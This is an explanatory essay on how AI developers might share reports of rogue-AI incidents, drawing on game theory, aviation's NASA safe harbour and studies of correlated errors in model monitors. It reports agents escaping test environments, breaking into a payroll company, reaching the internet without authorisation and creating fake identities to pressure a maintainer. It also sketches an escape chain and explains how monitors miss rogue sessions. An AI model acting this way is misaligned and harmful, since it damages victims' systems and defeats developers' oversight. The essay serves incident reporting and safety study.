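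These leaks reduce the harm from sharing, because a report hurts its sender only by revealing what rivals would not have learned anyway. If B would have learned two-thirds of what A's report reveals anyway, A loses an advantage of 5 instead of 15. In the repeated game, the discount factor needed to sustain sharing then drops from 0.44 to 0.29.

However, this assumes that B doesn't also learn of the danger from the leak. If B would have read about it in a system card anyway, A's report is worth less to B as well. A's report can still reach B earlier, because system cards usually appear when a model is released, which may be months after an incident in training. It can also reach more firms than a researcher who changes jobs, who tells one competitor at most. A therefore has a strong case for quickly reporting anything likely to come out later, since it gives up little and others can act sooner.

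In the invented incident, the payroll company could announce the break-in at any time, so A gains little by hiding it. The model's hacking ability will become clear after the launch next month. But no customer, journalist or victim can see that A's monitor read the transcripts of all 12 runs and rated them harmless. Other developers, who may be relying on a similar monitor, will learn of that failure only if A reports it or a former employee talks about it.

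## How a rogue AI differs from the threats these practices were built for

A bank that reports a fake invoice is the victim of a crime, while a developer that reports a rogue AI is admitting that its monitor failed and that its own product broke into someone else's computers. A rogue AI may also be able to read or corrupt the shared warnings, and it may closely resemble the software meant to catch it. The first serious case might do too much damage for anyone to learn from it.

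### Reporting one's own agent

Regulators can fine a developer based on its own report, customers can cancel their contracts, and a victim's lawyers can quote the report in court. The October 2026 US guidance recommends that companies write an after-action report, but a National Law Review article by a law firm's staff points out that the guidance does not address legal privilege, which lets a company keep communications with its lawyers out of court. The article advises companies to put investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. That makes sense for a single company, but a company can lose the privilege by showing a document to a rival, so it may be least willing to share its most thorough account of an incident.

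Current reporting laws don't fill the gap. GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, reports that California officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European Union, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share what they learn. The brief recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and suggests trying out safe harbours for companies that report early and candidly.

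#### How aviation does it

American aviation has had a safe harbour for about 50 years. The investigation of a 1974 airline crash found that people in the industry had not been sharing safety information, according to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the pilots' association AOPA. The next year the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), invited pilots, controllers, mechanics and others to report hazards, including their own mistakes. It chose NASA to collect the reports because NASA could keep the senders anonymous.

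FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how a pilot who drifts from an assigned altitude can report it to NASA. The report includes an identification strip with the pilot's name, which NASA's staff can use to contact the pilot with questions. They then stamp the strip, return it as proof that the pilot reported, and keep no copy. They delete everything that could identify anyone in the report, pass urgent hazards to the FAA and publish their findings. The FAA promises not to seek the reports or use them to punish anyone, and it says NASA has never breached confidentiality.

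If the FAA learns of the mistake from another source, such as a controller, it can still find the pilot at fault, but it imposes no fine or suspension if the pilot meets four conditions. The table compares the pilot with a developer whose agent got out of a test.

| Condition | The pilot | The developer |
|---|---|---|
| The violation was inadvertent | Met, if the pilot simply lost track of altitude | Open to dispute if staff had dismissed earlier alerts |
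| It involved no crime, accident or lack of competence | Met | Met for many near misses, but doubtful if the agent broke into a company |
| The FAA has found no other violation in the past five years | Met by a pilot with a clean record | Hard to meet for a company that runs millions of tests |
| The report went in within 10 days of when the person knew, or should have known | Easy, because the pilot usually notices at once | Hard, because a developer may take months to notice |

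NASA protects people who send it reports, but the exclusions matter just as much. It tells people not to send reports of accidents or crimes, and it forwards any it receives to the authorities with the sender's name attached.

Most of the evidence that the system works shows only that people use it. Boldmethod, a pilot-training site, calls it "a huge success" and cites more than 1.5 million reports. AOPA notes that pilots often file to obtain the waiver, which suggests that limited immunity brings in reports they otherwise wouldn't file. This somewhat supports premise 4, that firms would contribute despite the exposure. But the number of reports doesn't show how many accidents they prevented, and the FAA's circular gives no estimate. Better aircraft and training also made flying safer over the same decades, so the effect of the reports would be hard to isolate.

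#### What a version for AI would need

Aviation's waiver protects individuals, but in AI the main exposure falls on companies. *NASA clarifies its aviation safety reporting system* (Gilbert, 2007) explains that a captain can't file on behalf of the first officer, because only the person named on the report's identification strip gets immunity. A similar scheme could protect an engineer who reports a near miss at a developer, but the developer would still be exposed, because the industry is so small that removing names hides little.

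A law could extend the protection to companies by copying the FAA's distinction between the report and the event. Regulators and victims could not use the report against the developer, but they could still act on anything they learned elsewhere. That works in aviation because radar and other people's accounts often provide independent evidence. After a control incident, the developer may hold nearly all the evidence, so protecting the report could leave the victim with a right to sue but little evidence to support the case. A safe harbour for AI would therefore have to require the developer to tell the victim what happened, and it would suit near misses much better than break-ins.

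Immunity makes reporting less risky, but a developer may still prefer to say nothing. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, proposes liability safe harbours and a kind of bond. Developers would pay in before joining a reporting scheme and get the money back gradually if they took part in good faith. Somebody would still have to judge good faith, which is difficult when a developer may sincerely believe it has nothing to report.

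### Warnings that the adversary can read or corrupt

Conficker's author changed the worm within weeks of the working group's announcement, and other attackers also follow what defenders publish. TechRadar's *What happens when we unmask the hackers?* reports that the group behind TRITON, malware that targets industrial safety systems, has monitored public coverage of its activities. Exposed attackers may go quiet, change their methods or "get angry".

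Publishing attackers' methods can still help defenders, because changing methods takes attackers time and money. *Can IOCs Impose Cost?*, by Bouwman, Ethembabaoglu and colleagues, reports that US officials have defended publication on these grounds. But Columbia SIPA's *The Impact of Information Disclosures on APT Operations* (2020), a student research project, warns that disclosure may also make attackers more sophisticated and resilient. AI has made the published reports easier to exploit. The security company Trend Micro found criminals using AI to analyse the reports and refine their own tactics, according to ITPro's *Hackers are using AI to dissect threat intelligence reports*.

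There is less evidence on planted entries, and most of it comes from tests and warnings. *Challenges and Opportunities of Blockchain for Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing* (2022) describes how attackers could flood a sharing platform with bogus reports so that a victim's real warning goes unnoticed. *AuthRank* (2025) adds that false entries in open feeds can spread widely once AI systems start reading those feeds automatically, because many organisations use the same ones.

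Experts may not catch fake threat intelligence. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review, cites a test in which professional threat hunters were as likely to believe fake intelligence as real, and accepted most of the fakes. Only ten people took part, so the exact rate is unreliable, but experience alone didn't protect them.

#### What a capable AI would change

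Thieves have to break in or find a dishonest member to read a closed centre's warnings, but a developer's own models may already have permission to read them, because the company uses those models to search its logs and summarise incidents. A model could also write plausible false reports faster than a centre's analysts could check them. None of the 2026 incidents described so far involved an agent reading or corrupting a shared feed, so both remain possibilities to plan for.

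Developers could reduce these risks with ordinary precautions, such as accepting reports only from vetted members that sign them digitally, and keeping the reports out of training data and away from any model under investigation. They could also ask for evidence that the agent could not have altered. The Mitiga co-founder who wrote in TechRadar recommends relying on logs that the receiving system creates and treating an agent's account of itself as an unverified claim. For example, a report of a break-in would be more credible if it came with the victim's own server log.

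Many fixes also work even if the adversary knows about them. Reading about a closed network connection or a cancelled password doesn't let an agent use it. Canaries and detection rules may stop working once an agent knows about them, so developers could share fixes widely and keep detection methods within a much smaller group.

### Monitors that resemble what they monitor

If a rogue AI can act faster than people can respond, developers may want their AI systems to exchange warnings directly. Participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop warned that agent failures could outpace human responders, MeriTalk reports. One company's monitor would flag an agent that had reached the internet from a sealed environment and send a structured record to the other companies. Each recipient's system would turn the record into a search of its own logs, run it and return the result. This would automate the translation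 between companies' log formats, which an engineer would otherwise have to do.

Security companies have only begun to use large language models. *A SoK for SoCs* (2026) found that three of its 18 participants used them. It also cites a measurement in which 67% of security vendors analysed threats but only 17% shared intelligence. Faster analysis would not remove whatever keeps the other vendors from sharing.

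Developers could partly automate their response to warnings. Software could pause a test without a person's approval, since a false alarm would only waste some computing time. Suspending a hospital's agent because of a warning from a rival's AI system could do real harm, so it would need a person's approval or much stronger evidence.

#### How often models make the same mistakes

These exchanges would be most useful if one company's monitor could catch what another's had missed, but models from different companies often fail on the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one leaderboard with 71 of them, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong answers would have produced a match a third of the time. More accurate models shared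 more errors, even when different companies had built them.

A panel of models can therefore contain much less independent judgement than its size suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences related to each other, for example whether one followed from the other. The majority vote was right 72% of the time, but would have been right about 94% of the time if the models' errors had been independent. Cleverer ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong in about 9% of cases.

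Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means the models always fail together. A standard formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. The three models were therefore equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent judges.

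The table shows estimates of how many of 1,000 rogue sessions would get past different monitors, assuming the models make errors in monitoring at the same rates as in these results. A session gets past two monitors only if both miss it.

| Monitors | Rogue sessions missed |
|---|---|
| One leading model that misses 8% | 80 |
| Two such models with unrelated errors | 6 |
| Two such models with a correlation of 0.56 | 48 |
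| One such model and a small open-weight model that misses 34%, with a correlation of 0.07 | 36 |

The small open-weight model makes about four times as many errors as another leading model, but it is a better second monitor because its errors are different from the first monitor's. But if it also misjudged 34% of harmless sessions, it would raise 3.4 million false alarms in 10 million sessions, so a developer could use it only to recheck a small group of sessions, such as those from a test environment that had already caused trouble.

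Hossain and colleagues found that differences between models don't always improve a vote. Adding five small open-weight models to six leading ones roughly doubled the effective number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But a majority vote of the GPT, Claude and Grok models alone was still slightly more accurate, at 93.3% compared with 91.5%.

It isn't clear why the errors coincide. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 among three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. It suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar designs as possible causes. Competing developers are unlikely to remove any of these just to improve monitoring.

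A related problem is that a model can favor similar models when judging them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine models marked other models' answers. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for those models' accuracy. A monitor might similarly accept a rogue agent's reasoning because the monitor would have reasoned the same way.

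None of these studies tested whether models can spot a rogue agent, so the rates could be quite different in practice. A monitor that reads transcripts also has much more information than a model answering a multiple-choice question. But the results cast doubt on the October guidance's recommendation that companies use models from outside the originating model's family to cross-check key facts. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared almost as many errors as models from the same company. The guidance also calls for people to verify those facts, which is probably more useful. Network logs and canaries don't depend on a model's judgement.

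Similarity between developers' models also strengthens part of the case for sharing, which depends on one developer's rogue AI being of some concern to the others. Models that make the same mistakes are more likely to misbehave in the same situations. This makes a rival's report more relevant, even though it makes the rival's monitor less useful as a second opinion.

### Learning from near misses

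Banks got better at blocking fake invoices because they survived many losses and could compare cases, try a remedy and check whether losses fell. The worst case for a rogue AI, such as copies running beyond its developer's reach, might leave no one able to try again. Developers would have to learn from less severe incidents.

Other dangerous industries already collect reports of such events. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and counts near misses as incidents. It lists uses for the reports, including finding new risks, checking whether safety measures work and pricing insurance.

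Near misses would be informative if a disaster had to pass through the same stages. Suppose an agent would have to get out of its test environment, obtain passwords and set up a copy of itself on an outside machine. If pooled records showed that safeguards failed at these stages in 1 of 100, 1 of 50 and 1 of 200 attempts, developers could multiply these rates to estimate the chance of all three failures at one in a million, without having seen the full sequence. They would also know that password protection needed the most attention. The estimate is probably too low, because an agent skilled enough to get past the first safeguard is likely to be better than average at getting past the others.

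The events at OpenAI offer some support. Its agents' unauthorised messages and internet access in May 2026 closely resembled their behaviour around the Hugging Face breach in July, so staff who investigated the May events as near misses would have been studying behaviour relevant to the later breach.

#### When a near miss could mislead

Developers record only the near misses they notice. If a more capable system hid what it was doing, its developer might record fewer near misses even as the danger grew. A falling count could therefore mean either that the safeguards were working or that monitoring was failing.

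The response to a near miss can also make the next one harder to see. If a developer trains a model against every escape that its monitor catches, the model may learn to avoid the monitor rather than stay inside its limits. National Law Review reports that the October guidance recommends that recovery after an incident in training neither reinforce the behaviour nor make later misbehaviour harder to detect. Developers that share a remedy should therefore also share how they checked that the behaviour had stopped.

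Records may also go out of date quickly, because developers replace their leading models within months, whereas an airline can fly the same type of aircraft for decades. A failure rate measured on last year's model may be wrong for this year's, although a fault in a test environment can persist through several models.

The disagreement depends mostly on whether a disaster would develop from the kind of behaviour already on record. A near miss between two planes is a short distance from a collision, but an agent that wanders through an open connection may have little in common with one that carefully conceals a plan. However, the 2026 incidents include some deception, such as the fake identities that Claude Mythos 5 created to pressure a software maintainer. Near misses can therefore reveal early forms of concealment, at least when the people targeted notice them.

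Many of those people work for the developers' customers. According to the TechRadar article, a developer can see what its agent requested, but only the customer can see what the request did inside its systems. If an agent tried to place an unauthorised order and the customer's purchasing software rejected it, the customer might have the best record of the near miss. A pool limited to developers would miss many events like this.

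### Developers outside the pool

If rogue AI at one company can harm everyone, warning each other only partly protects the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. Suppose members' systems account for 60% of the risk of a serious incident, and sharing halves the risk from each member's systems. The total risk then falls by 30%. If non-members grow and members' share of the risk drops to 30%, the same sharing reduces the total by only 15%.

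Chinese developers are among the most important non-members. Chinese rules from 2023 require providers of generative AI to act promptly when they find illegal content or misuse, and to inform the authorities, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). The rules do not cover agents that act without instruction, and the reports go to the government instead of competitors. Commercial conflict also makes direct exchange harder. American developers have been pooling evidence against companies that copy their models, so they may hesitate to send those companies a candid account of how a monitor failed.

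The company that publishes an open-weight model doesn't see what the model does on other people's machines, so it may have no transcripts to share. It also can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. Whoever runs the model has the records, and may be a small firm that has never heard of a sharing centre. According to Muncaster, the Shared AI Findings Exchange intends its procedures to apply equally to open and proprietary systems, which would at least give such a firm somewhere to report.

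Members can still help non-members without admitting them to the group. OpenAI's July announcement was public, so a developer in Beijing could have used it to search its own records, as Anthropic did. A warning about a faulty test environment reveals little and is safe to publish once the supplier has fixed it. Detailed reports on monitors are riskier to publish, so non-members would learn that something had gone wrong but often wouldn't get the detail needed to find the same weakness in their own monitors.
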